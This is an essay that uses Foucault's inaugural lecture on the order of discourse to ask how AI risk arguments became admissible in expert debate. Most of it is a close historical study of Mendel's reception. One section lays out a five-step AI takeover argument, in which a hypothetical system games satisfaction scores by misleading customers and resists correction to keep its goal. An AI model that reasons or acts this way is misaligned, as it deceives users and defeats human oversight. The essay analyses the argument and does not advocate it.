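# Foucault's procedures of exclusion and the admission of AI risk arguments into expert debate

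## What are Foucault's procedures of exclusion, and what are the AI risk arguments?

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who studied how societies come to treat some statements as knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault (1926–1984)* describes his work as philosophically oriented historical research, and reports that late in life he insisted it all belonged to one project, a history of the production of truth. Foucault's *The Order of Discourse* is the text of his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in Paris, which he gave on 2 December 1970. The lecture is about discourse, which means what people say and write on a matter and the rules on who may say what, where and how.

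AI risk arguments are arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They were long marginal among AI researchers and entered expert debate after about 2014. Foucault's lecture provides terms for describing what such an entry involves. The lecture does not discuss AI, and no published study appears to have applied it to these arguments, so the fit needs to be checked point by point.

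### The lecture and its text

Foucault gave the lecture to mark his appointment to a new chair at the Collège. The professors had elected him in April 1970, when he was 43, to a chair in the History of Systems of Thought, which replaced that of the late philosopher Jean Hyppolite, according to the foreword to Foucault's *Il faut défendre la société*. He used the lecture to announce a programme of research, and presented its central hypothesis as the "very provisional theatre" of work still under way. In *It was fifty years ago today* (Progressive Geographies, 2020), the Foucault scholar Stuart Elden sees the lecture as a transition between the books of the 1960s and the later work on power. A week after the lecture, Foucault began a course on the will to know that took up its main theme.

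The text that people now read is longer than the talk. In the 1971 book edition, Foucault noted that he was restoring passages he had shortened or changed for lack of time. The Collège had printed an earlier version, close to what he said that evening. Elden compared the two versions line by line for Progressive Geographies' *Foucault's Inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, L'ordre du discours* (2019) and found hundreds of differences, including additions of several pages. A page-by-page outline by García Landa, in *Notes sur L'Ordre du discours*, shows what two of the largest additions contain: the conditions that a statement must meet to belong to a discipline, and the limits on who may speak. These parts of the scheme are the most relevant to a scientific field, and the 1970 audience probably heard a less detailed version of them.

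### Three procedures of exclusion

Foucault hypothesises that every society controls, selects, organises and redistributes what people say through procedures whose role is to ward off the powers and dangers of discourse. On his account, speech is dangerous because people not only describe their struggles in words but also fight for the right to speak with authority. He therefore calls discourse "the power which is to be seized".

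Foucault's "procedures of exclusion" are prohibition, the division between reason and madness, and the division between true and false. Prohibition is the most familiar. A society may forbid a subject, confine it to certain occasions, or reserve it for certain speakers, and these restrictions usually work together. A doctor may ask about a patient's sexual habits in the consulting room but not at a dinner party, and the clinic's receptionist may not ask at all. Foucault thought the prohibitions of his day were densest around sexuality and politics.

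Foucault also doubted that taboos simply lift with time. He suggested that between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, the rules on sexual speech shifted from the confessional, where people named and classified forbidden acts in explicit detail, to medicine and psychiatry, which took up the subject on their own terms. He offered this as a hypothesis, before doing the research. If he was right, a subject that people have recently become free to discuss may come with new rules.

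The division between reason and madness works through the speaker. Since the Middle Ages, Foucault says, a madman's words had no ordinary standing in Europe. They were worthless as evidence in law, they could not authenticate a deed or a contract, and they could not even turn bread into the body of Christ at Mass. Yet people might also credit the madman with telling the future, or with seeing what the wise had missed. Either way nobody weighed what he said as they would weigh another person's statement. Foucault claims that no doctor before the end of the eighteenth century thought of finding out what was in this speech, although it was by his words that people recognised the man as mad. (The support for so sweeping a claim would have to come from his earlier research on madness; the lecture supplies none.)

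Foucault anticipates the objection that psychoanalysis has ended the division between reason and madness. He grants that doctors now listen, but only as doctors to patients, within institutions and a body of theory that settle beforehand who interprets whom, so the division has moved rather than disappeared. Forecasts of catastrophe can be treated in the same two ways as the madman's speech: a listener can dismiss the speaker as a crank or revere him as a prophet, and in both cases leave the reasoning unexamined.

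Foucault calls it "perhaps risky" to put the division between true and false on the same list. He says this division is driven by the will to truth, meaning the way a society, with the support of its institutions, separates true statements from false ones. He argues that this way has changed. In his account, the Greek poets of the sixth century BC took true discourse to be what the right person pronounced according to the right ritual. It dispensed justice, and when it foretold the future it helped to bring that future about. A century later, truth depended on a statement's content and its relation to the thing it referred to. This new division excluded the sophists, who taught argument and persuasion.

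Another shift came around 1600, above all in England, when inquirers began to look for objects they could observe, measure and classify. Their task became to see and verify rather than to read and comment. García Landa thinks Foucault is probably alluding to Francis Bacon, the English philosopher of experimental science. Teaching, publishing, libraries, learned societies and laboratories give the will to truth institutional support. So does the way a society distributes knowledge. Foucault illustrates this with an old Greek principle that democracies may teach arithmetic, because it concerns relations of equality, but oligarchies should teach only geometry, because it demonstrates proportions within inequality.

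Foucault says that the will to truth has been absorbing prohibition and the division of madness for centuries. His most concrete example of its pressure on other kinds of discourse is criminal law. Jurists first justified the penal system with a theory of justice, then from the nineteenth century turned to sociology, psychology, medicine and psychiatry, as though the law's own authority were no longer enough. In his account, bare prohibitions grow weaker and reasons with scientific standing replace them. If Foucault is right about this shift, we should expect few open taboos in a modern research field. People who want to keep a claim out will instead call it untestable, speculative or outside the field's scope, and they may be correct.

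### Truth inside a discourse and truth over centuries

Foucault counts the division between true and false as a means of exclusion. He raises the objection himself that a false statement is false whatever institutions are like, and he grants most of it. In his view, at the level of a single proposition, "on the inside of a discourse", the division is not arbitrary, modifiable, institutional or violent. A chemist who reports the wrong boiling point, for example, is mistaken regardless of what any institution decides.

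Readers of the older English translation can easily miss the concession. Rupert Swyer's translation, *The Discourse on Language* (Foucault, 1972), has only "as a proposition" and omits the words about standing inside a discourse. Foucault News' *Orders of discourse* reprints corrections that Meaghan Morris compiled in 1979, in which she comments that the meaning of the French is "rather the opposite". Ian McLeod's 1981 translation includes the full phrase.

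Someone who asks whether a statement is true usually takes the method of deciding for granted. Foucault asks how people came to decide in that way, about those objects and with those instruments. Looking across centuries, he finds that the method varied, that institutions upheld it, and that it excluded some speakers and topics. In Greece, for example, people once believed a pronouncement because a qualified man had made it in due form, but Plato would not have accepted that as a reason to believe it. Neither Plato nor the earlier audience need have made a mistake by their own standards, because the standards had changed. Foucault adds that people rarely notice the will to truth, because they see the truths it yields and suppose that only truth was at stake.

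Sabot (2020), in *Michel Foucault et les aventures de la vérité*, discusses two common objections to Foucault. The first is that he makes truth an instrument of domination, with a will to power behind every claim to know. The second is that he is a relativist about history, for whom each period has its own standards and science makes no progress from ignorance towards truth. Sabot replies that Foucault was asking under what conditions a body of discourse could claim to be true at all, which is a different question from that of the historian who measures past science by present results. Sabot adds that Foucault treated truth as ground on which people fight and can resist, and not only as a weapon of the powerful. This answers the charge about domination better than the charge of relativism, since Sabot himself says that Foucault deliberately adopted an epistemological "relativism" in the 1960s.

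Studying AI risk arguments does not require settling that dispute. A person can hold that the arguments are sound or unsound regardless of who makes them, and still want to know why researchers examined them in one decade and not in the decade before. The caveat in the lecture allows for this position. It also sets a limit, because the history of how a claim came to be examined cannot replace examining the claim itself.

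### Commentary, author and discipline

Foucault thinks exclusion acts on discourse from outside. He describes another group of procedures, beginning with commentary, that work within discourse to limit chance and novelty. Most societies, he supposes, have texts that people keep repeating and explaining, such as scripture, statutes, literary classics and, to some extent, scientific works. These texts give rise to endless new writing; the *Odyssey* led to translations, classroom explications and Joyce's *Ulysses*. But Foucault sees a paradox in commentary, because commentators may say something new only if it counts as what the text already said.

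Foucault uses "author" to mean a principle for grouping texts, though he does not deny that individuals write them. A contract has a signatory but no author in this sense, whereas readers expect a novelist's name to give unity to everything published under it. In the Middle Ages, a scientific proposition drew part of its credit from the person who had stated it. Since the seventeenth century, according to Foucault, the name has come to serve only as a label for a theorem, an effect or a syndrome, while in literature it has grown more important. This contrast is probably too sharp. Scientists do not cite a colleague's fame as proof, but it affects which papers they read and therefore which claims get tested.

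A discipline, in Foucault's sense, is a body of objects, methods, rules and accepted propositions that governs which new statements people can make. It differs from commentary because its members must always be able to produce new propositions, and from the author principle because anyone with the training can use its tools, whoever invented them. It never contains everything true about its subject. Foucault holds that a statement must meet a discipline's conditions, which he calls being "in the true", before its members can call it true or false. He gives Mendel's work on heredity as an example of work that did not meet them.

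### Who may speak

The remaining procedures restrict who may speak. Foucault introduces them with a story about a Japanese shogun of the early seventeenth century, who had heard that Europeans owed their superiority in navigation, trade and war to mathematics. In the story, the shogun kept an English sailor, Will Adams, at his palace and took lessons from him alone. Adams was a carpenter who had taught himself geometry in a shipyard. The shogun kept power and lived to an old age, and Japan had no mathematicians until the nineteenth century. Foucault does not vouch for the story, and he rejects its moral that Europe shares knowledge freely while despots hoard it. He says that exchange in Europe also takes place within complex systems of restriction.

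He describes four of these systems. Ritual sets the qualifications a speaker needs and the gestures and circumstances that must accompany the words, as in a court or a church. Societies of discourse ("fellowships" in Swyer's translation) circulate discourse among their own members. The model is the ancient reciters of Greek epic. Apprenticeship admitted a person to both the group and its secret, and listeners and reciters could not exchange roles. Foucault sees remnants of this practice in technical and scientific secrets and in the way medical discourse circulates.

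Doctrine seems to work the other way, since a religious or political group wants as many people as possible to repeat its beliefs. But doctrine still restricts speech, because it ties statements to their speakers. A member who says the wrong thing becomes a heretic, and outsiders read the statement as a sign of class, nation or interest. Foucault contrasts this with scientific disciplines, which control the form and content of what someone says but not the person who says it. The contrast gives a test for any dispute among experts. When opponents reply to a forecast by asking which camp the forecaster belongs to, they are treating the forecast as doctrine, even if it appeared in a journal.

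Education also belongs here, under what Foucault calls the social appropriation of discourse. Schooling can in principle give anyone access to any kind of discourse, but its distribution follows existing social distances and conflicts. An education system is therefore also a political means of keeping or changing who has command of which knowledge. García Landa finds it curious that Foucault then hardly discusses academies and universities, which are societies of discourse in the most literal sense. The omission is serious for a scientific field, where much of the selection happens through appointments, peer review and grants, none of which the lecture describes in detail.

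Foucault concedes that separating these systems is abstract, since they usually occur together. He proposes two kinds of inquiry for studying them. Critical inquiry examines how a form of exclusion arose, what need it answered, how far it constrained people and how far they got round it. Genealogical inquiry, his name for the history of how discourse forms, examines what people managed to say with the help of the constraints or in spite of them. He warns against imagining that a vast unspoken discourse lies beneath the rules and only needs to be released. The warning is useful for AI risk, because it is tempting to tell that story as the liberation of a truth that already existed in finished form.

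### The basic AI risk argument

AI risk arguments come in many versions, but most share a basic structure. That structure does not depend on machines hating people or having feelings of any kind.

1. Developers will build AI systems that outperform people at most of the tasks that give people control over their circumstances, including planning, research, programming and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will act in pursuit of goals, choosing actions for their expected results, because systems of that kind are useful and profitable.
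3. Developers do not know how to specify a goal completely, or how to make sure that training instils the goal they had in mind. Some capable systems will therefore pursue something other than what people want. A system that its owners train to raise customer satisfaction scores, for example, may learn to get high scores from customers whom it has misled.
4. Whatever its final goal, a system will usually do better at it by staying in operation, by gaining resources and by preventing changes to the goal. A system with a faulty goal thus has grounds to resist correction.
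5. If such a system is capable enough, its resistance will succeed. People will then lose control for good, and they may die out if the system's use of resources leaves no room for them.

The argument needs every step, so a critic has to refute only one. Many critics reject the first because they think such capability is far off or impossible. Others accept it but deny the second or the third, arguing that useful systems could remain tools without goals of their own, or that developers could correct faults as they appear, as engineers do with other machines. The fourth step is about means and ends, and people disagree about how strongly it holds for systems that are actually built. A critic can answer the fifth by saying that many systems and institutions would check one another, so no single failure would be final. Some versions of the argument respond to this objection by no longer assuming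 a single system. In these versions, people hand over one decision after another to AI systems because doing so benefits them, until they can no longer take the decisions back.

The steps also differ in the evidence that could bear on them, which affects how a research field can deal with them. Researchers can test the third step on existing systems by training one and examining what it has learned to pursue. The problem behind this step, making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, is called alignment. Researchers can test parts of the fourth step in the same way, in controlled settings. The fifth, taken as a whole, describes an outcome that nobody could observe and then report, so the case for it has to rest on inference from the other steps.

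The change in how experts handled this argument needs explaining. Before about 2014, it circulated mainly among a small number of philosophers, futurists and computer scientists, and most AI researchers saw no reason to answer it. A decade later, AI researchers were publishing on it, running experiments on parts of it, accepting funding to work on it and attacking it in print. The argument already existed in outline before the change, so its invention cannot explain the timing. New evidence might explain it, as might new funding or the reputations of the people who took up the argument.

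### Admissible and accepted

This change is in whether the argument is admissible, which is different from whether experts accept it. A claim is admissible in a field when the field's members treat it as something to publish, test, fund or refute instead of dismissing it unexamined, and it is accepted when most of them believe it.

Suppose a chemist proposes that a blood-pressure drug slows dementia. A journal publishes the proposal, a foundation pays for a trial, and the trial finds no effect. The claim was admissible from the day the editor sent it to reviewers, but the field never accepted it. Now suppose someone writes to the same journal that dementia is a punishment for the sins of one's grandparents. The editor neither commissions a trial nor prints a rebuttal. Both claims may be false, but only the first received the kind of attention that could have shown it was false.

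Admissibility comes in degrees and varies with the setting. A claim may be welcome at a workshop but not at the main conference, or respectable among philosophers but embarrassing among engineers. Admissibility also means more than permission to speak, since people were always free to publish warnings about AI in books and on websites. A field's refusal to examine a claim is not in itself a sign of prejudice, because its members have limited time and most of the claims they decline to examine do not merit it.

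A survey can measure acceptance by asking researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is. Admission shows in what they do, which includes the papers they review, the experiments they run and the grants they award. A careful refutation in a leading journal is therefore evidence that the field has admitted the argument, even if it concludes that the argument is poor.

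## What does it mean to be "in the true", and was Mendel outside it?

A claim can be correct even when the experts of the day are in no position to judge it. Foucault's example is Gregor Mendel (1822–1884), an Augustinian friar in Brünn, now Brno in the Czech Republic, who crossed pea plants and published his results in 1866. Biologists made little of the paper for 34 years, then hailed it as the foundation of genetics. Foucault explains this by saying that Mendel's statements did not meet the conditions for belonging to the biology of his time. Historians have since revised much of the story Foucault relied on, so his account of those conditions needs to be separated from his use of Mendel to illustrate them.

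### Three conditions for belonging to a discipline

According to Foucault, a discipline leaves out some truths about its subject and also contains errors. Some of these errors were useful, and their role often can't be separated from that of the truths, so he doesn't see them as mere leftovers from an earlier age. Whether true or false, a statement has to meet three conditions to count as botanical or medical.

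To be "in the true", a statement must concern the right objects for its discipline. From the end of the seventeenth century, a botanical statement had to deal with a plant's visible structure, its close and distant resemblances to other plants, or the mechanism of its fluids. In the sixteenth century it could also deal with what the plant symbolised, and in antiquity with its virtues, the powers people credited it with. If a writer in 1750 explained what the lily symbolised, botanists would have said he was not doing botany, even though he had made no mistake about lilies.

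To belong to a discipline, a proposition must also use the right conceptual or technical instruments. Doctors had long explained illness by engorgement, overheated liquids and dried-out solids. From the nineteenth century, according to Foucault, a statement in those terms fell outside medicine and passed for private fantasy or folklore. Doctors could instead speak of irritation, inflammation or the degeneration of tissues. Foucault points out that the new terms were just as metaphorical as the old ones, but they described functions that an organ or tissue performs well or badly, rather than substances and their qualities.

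Finally, a statement must fit a theoretical horizon, roughly the range of problems that make sense within the theory of the day. Up to the eighteenth century, scholars could respectably search for the original language of mankind. In the second half of the nineteenth century, that search alone made a linguist's work look like a daydream. Foucault hesitates to call it an error, presumably because linguists no longer thought the question had right and wrong answers.

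The lecture documents none of these examples. The conditions also overlap, since a change of theory usually brings new objects and new instruments. The linguists had a good reason for their attitude. Speech leaves no fossils, so no evidence then available could have favoured one candidate for the first language over another. This condition was sensible, but Foucault gives no way to tell sensible conditions from arbitrary ones.

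### "In the true" and the disciplined error

Foucault credits the phrase "in the true" to his mentor Georges Canguilhem (1904–1995), a philosopher and historian of biology and medicine, but gives no reference. The most likely source is Canguilhem's 1964 lecture on Galileo. In everyday French, *être dans le vrai* just means to be right, but in Foucault's use a statement can be in the true and still be wrong. The philosopher Ian Hacking later made a similar distinction between statements that are true and statements that are candidates for being true or false. Whether being in the true makes a statement more likely to be true is a separate question.

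Foucault allows that a person may say something true outside any discipline, but he doubts that a person can make an error there, because "error can only arise and be decided inside a definite practice". Taken literally, this is inconsistent: if a statement made outside a discipline can be true, then anyone who denies it from the same position says something false. The remark makes better sense if "error" means a verdict. People outside a discipline have no agreed method for finding a claim wrong, so they keep or forget it without ever refuting it. Foucault calls the things a discipline keeps out in this way "monsters".

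A disciplined error is a false statement that follows the discipline's rules. The example in the lecture is Matthias Schleiden, a German botanist of the generation before Mendel, who denied that plants reproduce sexually. Schleiden thought that the embryo grew out of the tip of the pollen tube, so that pollen did not fertilise anything. He had studied visible structures under a microscope, and his claim bore on a question that botanists were debating. Other botanists could examine the same structures and show that he was wrong, and they did.

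Canguilhem (1994) argues in *A Vital Rationalist*, a collection of his writings in English, that false science never encounters falsehood, never renounces anything and never has to change its language. This makes it the opposite of a disciplined error. These traits are a more useful mark of what lies outside a discipline than talk of monsters, because an observer can check for them by asking a claim's supporters what result would make them withdraw it.

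### The pea experiment

Mendel first tested varieties of the edible pea for two years to make sure they bred true, meaning that their offspring always had the parents' form. He picked seven pairs of contrasting traits, such as tall or short stems and round or wrinkled seeds. In *Mendel, Mendelism and Genetics*, the historian of science Robert Olby (1997) writes that Mendel raised about 10,000 plants.

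When Mendel crossed a round-seeded variety with a wrinkled-seeded one, every hybrid seed was round. He then let the hybrid plants fertilise themselves and counted 7,324 of their seeds, of which 5,474 were round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. The wrinkled form had disappeared for a generation and come back unaltered in about a quarter of the seeds. The other six pairs of characters also gave ratios close to 3 to 1. Mendel called the character that shows in the hybrid "dominant" and the hidden one "recessive".

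Mendel sowed the seeds and found that about a third of the round ones grew into plants that bore only round seeds, while the other two thirds behaved like the hybrids. So the 3:1 ratio breaks down into 1:2:1, with one part pure round, two parts hybrid and one part pure wrinkled.

If half of a hybrid's egg cells and half of its pollen cells carry *A* (round) and the rest carry *a* (wrinkled), and chance decides which pollen cell meets which egg cell, then four unions are equally likely: *A* with *A*, *A* with *a*, *a* with *A*, and *a* with *a*. One in four is pure round, two in four are hybrid, and one in four is pure wrinkled. Because the hybrids look round, an observer sees three round seeds for every wrinkled one. These proportions match the binomial expansion (*A* + *a*)² = *A*² + 2*Aa* + *a*².

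If two pairs of characters behave independently, their ratios multiply, so 3:1 combined with 3:1 gives 9:3:3:1. Parents that differ in *n* pairs of characters lead to 3ⁿ classes of offspring among 4ⁿ equally likely unions, and 2ⁿ of those classes breed true. For two pairs, there are sixteen unions and nine classes, four of which breed true. Olby regards this match between the variation of hybrids and the mathematics of combinations as the central point of Mendel's paper.

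### What was new in it

Foucault holds that Mendel's objects, methods and theoretical horizon were all alien to the biology of his time. Mendel isolated a new object, the hereditary trait. He separated it from the species, since he could follow seed roundness without regard to the rest of the plant, and from the sex that transmits it, since it made no difference whether the round-seeded parent supplied the pollen or the egg. He then followed the trait over an open-ended series of generations, in which it appeared and disappeared with a statistical regularity that could be seen only by counting many plants.

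The best evidence for this part of Foucault's account comes from people who had counts similar to Mendel's and did nothing with them. Olby gives two cases. Charles Darwin recorded the offspring of hybrids between ordinary snapdragons and a peloric kind, which has abnormally regular flowers. There were 88 normal plants, 37 peloric ones and 2 intermediates, a ratio of 2.38 normal to 1 peloric if the intermediates are left out. Darwin saw two opposing tendencies of unequal strength, and remarked that nobody had managed to draw up general rules on the subject. In 1899 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries reported 3,167 yellow and 1,092 white maize seeds, or 2.90 to 1, and commented only that the hybrids could reproduce the types of both parents. After reading Mendel, he reorganised his data and selected the experiments that agreed with Mendel's results.

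Olby concludes that a Mendelian ratio is a "theory-laden" fact, meaning that a person needs a theory to notice it. Darwin and de Vries had the numbers and were neither ignorant nor prejudiced, but they had no reason to regard 2.38 or 2.90 as an approximation of 3. This example supports Foucault's condition about instruments better than anything in the lecture does.

The lecture contrasts Mendel with Charles Naudin, a French botanist whose work on hybrids won a prize from the Académie des Sciences. Naudin held that hereditary traits are discrete. Foucault thinks that this idea, however strange, could enter biology "at least as an enigma", because biologists could see that it posed a puzzle. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan (1979), in *The Reification of Mendel*, adds that Naudin understood that traits separate in the offspring of hybrids because their sex cells had brought dissimilar material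 together, though he did not describe the ratios. Darwin corresponded with Naudin for twenty years and argued with his theory as scientists do with claims they regard as admissible, objecting that it could not explain why the traits of distant ancestors reappear.

The comparison with Naudin is also a problem for Foucault's claim that Mendel was not in the true. Two of the few people who discussed Mendel in the 1870s, Albert Blomberg in Uppsala and I. Schmalhausen in St Petersburg, thought his results resembled Naudin's. If Naudin was in the true, then on their reading Mendel already was too.

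### Canguilhem's case against precursors

The historian of biology Staffan Müller-Wille notes in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity* (2018) that Foucault's passage on Mendel relies heavily on Canguilhem. Canguilhem names Mendel among people who answered questions they had set themselves, in a language they had to create. He also gives Mendel's theory as an example of a discourse that nobody understood when Mendel first presented it and that a later discovery made intelligible.

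Canguilhem compares Mendel with Pierre Louis Maupertuis, an eighteenth-century French scholar whom most historians of biology had taken for a forerunner of genetics. Maupertuis studied how normal and abnormal traits pass down, used probabilities to decide whether an abnormality recurred in a family by chance, and explained hybrids by hereditary atoms that combine when animals mate. His work resembles Mendel's, but the two men wanted to know different things. People of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries collected hybrids and monsters to settle whether the embryo exists ready-made in the egg or the sperm, and they hoped for help with legal questions about paternity, the purity of bloodlines and the legitimacy of the aristocracy. In Canguilhem's account, Mendel cared about none of this. He used crossing to separate a type into its characters, which was why he needed large samples.

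Historians describe a precursor as someone who went part of the way along a path that another person later completed. Canguilhem replies that they must first establish that both people were on the same path, which requires that the earlier person asked the same question, for the same reasons and with the same guiding concepts. Aristarchus of Samos suggested in antiquity that the earth moves round the sun, and Copernicus cited him as an authority. Canguilhem still denies that Aristarchus was a precursor, because a concept takes its meaning from the system it belongs to. Copernicus was constructing a rational system of the heavens, and he criticised all earlier astronomy for failing to provide one.

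Applied strictly, the test would leave almost nobody with a predecessor, since no two systems of thought are identical. Canguilhem suggests a way to relax it when he remarks that a theory is woven of many strands, some new and some borrowed from older fabrics. Two people may share a concept and differ in their reasons for using it, so it is better to run the test strand by strand. (In that form it also suits the mathematicians who warned about intelligent machines in the middle of the twentieth century.)

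Canguilhem used the argument to show that Mendel had no precursors. He assumed that Mendel's work was the science of heredity. Foucault assumed this too, writing that Mendel "spoke the truth" and that biology had to change its objects before Mendel could enter the true. Neither asked whether Mendel and the geneticists of 1900 were on the same path, a question that Olby and Brannigan asked at the end of the 1970s.

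### How Mendel's contemporaries read him

If Mendel's statements had been monsters to the biologists of his day, there should be little evidence that anyone read them and understood how they fit into existing biology. Brannigan lists eight references to the pea paper from before 1900.

| Year | Writer and place of the reference | What the writer made of Mendel |
|---|---|---|
| 1869 | Hermann Hoffmann, a book on species and varieties | Hybrids tend to revert to the parent species |
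| 1872 | Albert Blomberg, dissertation at Uppsala | Discussed the pea experiments and compared them with Naudin's work |
| 1872 | Anton Besnard, a paper on hawkweeds in *Flora* | Cited the paper |
| 1874 | I. Schmalhausen, master's thesis at St Petersburg | Apparently understood both the separation of elements in the germ cells and the ratios |
| 1881 | W. O. Focke, a handbook of plant hybrids | Cited him 15 times; said that Mendel "believed" he had found constant proportions |
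| 1881 | George Romanes, *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | Took the name from Focke for a list of hybridists |
| 1881 | Benjamin Daydon Jackson, a guide to botanical literature | Took the reference from Focke, as one of some 6,000 |
| 1892 | L. H. Bailey, a paper on cross-breeding | Took the reference from Focke without having read Mendel |

This is a thin record for 34 years. Three of the eight writers copied Focke, and the one who seems to have grasped the argument, Schmalhausen, read it after finishing his own research. Romanes borrowed Darwin's copy of Focke's book, which still had some uncut pages, and neither man appears to have read the section on peas and their relatives. But the botanists who did read Mendel could easily describe what he had done. They classed him with other people who crossed plants (historians call them hybridists) and reported the result that interested them, that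 hybrids tend to return to the parental forms.

Mendel lectured to the Natural Science Society in Brünn on 8 February and 8 March 1865. Brannigan quotes a local daily that described the listeners' enthusiasm and singled out the numerical comparisons as worthy of notice, which contradicts the popular story that they sat in baffled silence. Two local obituaries in 1884 called his plant experiments epoch-making. This evidence is weaker than Brannigan makes it out to be, because a newspaper is not a botanical journal and obituaries of an abbot tend to be generous. The Society also posted the volume containing the paper to 138 addresses in various countries, including the Royal Society and the Linnean Society in London, but nobody in the English debate over evolution took it up.

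Brannigan was replying to historians such as Elizabeth Gasking, who had argued in 1959 that Mendel's approach to inheritance was foreign to the scientific thought of his time. Foucault's view is close to Gasking's, so Brannigan's counter-examples bear on it too. English horticulturalists had reported in 1799 and 1824 that one pea character masks another in the hybrid and that the hidden one returns in the next generation. In 1826 Augustin Sageret found that melon hybrids distribute their parents' characters instead of blending them. In the 1850s Johann Dzierzon, a beekeeper in nearby Silesia, reported that hybrid queens produced German and Italian drones in equal numbers, and Mendel also kept bees. Statistics were not unheard of either, since Francis Galton published his first notable statistical work on heredity only three years after Mendel's paper.

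Brannigan infers from this that Mendel's reputation was modest because he was so like his contemporaries. But he also calls it a "grave error" to treat Mendel as no different from his predecessors, because none of them had both worked out the ratios for crosses of this kind and explained them by the separation of factors in the sex cells. These statements are hard to reconcile. The evidence favours the second, more cautious one, since the parts of Mendel's argument were familiar but nobody had put them together.

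The most serious response came from Carl von Nägeli, a leading Swiss botanist who corresponded with Mendel for seven years. Nägeli believed that hereditary characters blend, and he probably thought Mendel's view of the germ cells mistaken or the peas untypical. Both men crossed hawkweeds, and Mendel's hybrids appeared to contradict his results with peas. Neither man knew that hawkweeds can set seed without fertilisation. Brannigan says that Nägeli got Mendel to take up the plant, while Olby says that Mendel's work on it was well under way before Nägeli encouraged it. Either way, Mendel tested his rule on a second plant by the accepted methods of his field, while Nägeli followed the work, and the rule seemed to fail. In 1869 Mendel himself warned against treating rules drawn from some hybrids as laws for hybrids in general. His rule was thus treated more like a disciplined error than like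 one of Foucault's monsters, which are never tested.

### The question Mendel was asking

In Mendel's time, it was respectable to ask whether crossing could produce new species. Olby traces the question to Carl Linnaeus, the eighteenth-century Swedish botanist who classified plants by their sexual organs and had his students look for species of hybrid origin. Academies in Holland, France and Prussia offered prizes for experiments on plant sexuality and hybrids, and Naudin was among the winners. Franz Unger, one of Mendel's teachers in Vienna, suggested that crossing was a source of new species. Mendel's pea experiments therefore belonged to the same debate as the dispute in which Schleiden made his disciplined error.

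The wording of Mendel's paper fits this background. Olby observes that its title, "Experiments on Plant Hybrids", does not mention heredity or its laws. Mendel wrote that he was looking for a general law of the formation and development of hybrids. He was especially interested in hybrids that breed true because, as Brannigan quotes him, "constant hybrids attain the status of new species". He even cited the botanist Max Wichura as having found such hybrids among willows, although Wichura had twice shown by experiment that willow hybrids revert. Olby attributes this citation to optimism. The last pages of the paper describe older experiments in which hybridists turned one species into another by repeated crossing. Many modern reprints omit these pages, which makes Mendel look more like a geneticist than he was.

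Olby also denies that Mendel had the concept of the gene. He bases this on a sentence in which Mendel says that only the differing elements exclude one another when a hybrid forms its germ cells. In genetics, a plant normally has two copies of each gene and puts one copy into each germ cell, whether or not the two are alike. If only unlike elements separated, a pure plant would pass on all its like elements together, and their number would grow with every fertilisation. Olby wrote in 1979 that Mendel therefore cannot have been thinking of paired elements. Mendel's notation also suggests this, because he wrote the offspring of a hybrid as *A* + 2*Aa* + *a*, where a geneticist would write *AA* + 2*Aa* + *aa*.

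These findings complicate the claim that Mendel spoke the truth. He was right about the ratios for peas and about differing elements separating in the germ cells. But the law of paired factors that schools teach under his name comes partly from his later readers. On Canguilhem's test, Mendel shared an experimental method and a set of ratios with the geneticists of 1900 but was asking a different question. Canguilhem's statement that Mendel neglected everything that had interested earlier students of hybrids fits Mendel's treatment of the peas but not the end of his paper.

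One reading does justice to both sides. From Linnaeus to Carl Friedrich Gärtner, whose 1849 book summed up thousands of crosses, hybridists kept revising their classification of hybrids as they found plants that did not fit it. These revisions gradually shifted attention from whole plants to single characters, although nobody set out to study inheritance. On this view, Mendel was doing what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science, meaning routine work within an accepted framework, and the next routine step took him beyond that framework. Botanists in the 1870s could therefore see him as one more hybridist, and geneticists in 1900 as one of themselves, without either group being careless.

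Commentators have read the closing remarks of Mendel's paper both as accepting evolution and as rejecting it, and he left no diary that might settle what he intended.

### How he entered the true

Foucault explains the change in 1900 conceptually, arguing that biology had to acquire a new range of objects before Mendel's propositions could appear correct. Some evidence supports this. By 1900 biologists were looking for material particles of inheritance, and August Weismann had argued that the germ cells are independent of the rest of the body. In July 1899 the English zoologist William Bateson told an audience that anyone who crosses two varieties should count, separately for each character, how many offspring resemble each parent. He had not yet read Mendel, whose paper contained such counts.

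Brannigan shows that the people involved also had their own reasons to promote Mendel. In the spring of 1900, de Vries announced a law of the separation of characters in hybrids. The German botanist Carl Correns, who had reached the same result, received the article on 21 April and finished his reply by the next evening. He called the discovery "Mendel's Law", crediting neither himself nor de Vries. In Brannigan's view, this took priority away from de Vries and settled the rivalry by giving it to Mendel, who was dead. De Vries never thought the law very important. He told Bateson in 1901 that it was an exception to the general rule of crossing, and he later declined to sign a petition for a memorial to Mendel.

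Bateson was in dispute with the biometricians, who studied heredity by measuring whole populations and believed that evolution works on small continuous differences. He thought it worked by jumps, and he had Mendel's paper translated and used it as evidence for his side, so the biometricians at first opposed it. In 1902 the statistician Udny Yule pointed out that if several factors affect one character, Mendel's scheme also yields continuous variation, so the two camps had no reason to disagree. Yule was right, and he wrote in terms that everyone involved understood. Yet his paper had little effect. According to Brannigan, who blames entrenched personalities, nobody in England made an important attempt to follow it up until 1918.

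Yule's paper is a clearer example than Mendel's of a true statement going unused. It was in the true by any standard, so the three conditions of a discipline do not explain what happened to it. Its readers had taken sides, and they judged a statement by which side it seemed to help, as adherents of a doctrine do in Foucault's scheme. Foucault's passage on Mendel does not mention such allegiances, although the lecture has the terms to describe them. Even in his own example, then, new concepts only partly explain why experts came to accept a claim.

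### What is left of the example

Müller-Wille sorts the commentators into those who thought Mendel was ahead of his time, those who thought he represented an older tradition, and more recent cultural historians who place him in a local setting that combined advanced and traditional strands of the life sciences. He concludes that one should not overestimate the coherence and dominance of supposed "paradigms", "epistemes" or "styles" in biology. In Foucault's books of the 1960s, an episteme is the framework that makes knowledge possible in a given period. The lecture uses different terms but also assumes a single framework when it sets Mendel against "the biology of his time". Hybridists, plant breeders, Darwinians and cell biologists had different questions and standards, so a statement could be in the true for some of them and not for others. It is therefore safer to ask which group of experts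 admitted a claim than whether science as a whole did.

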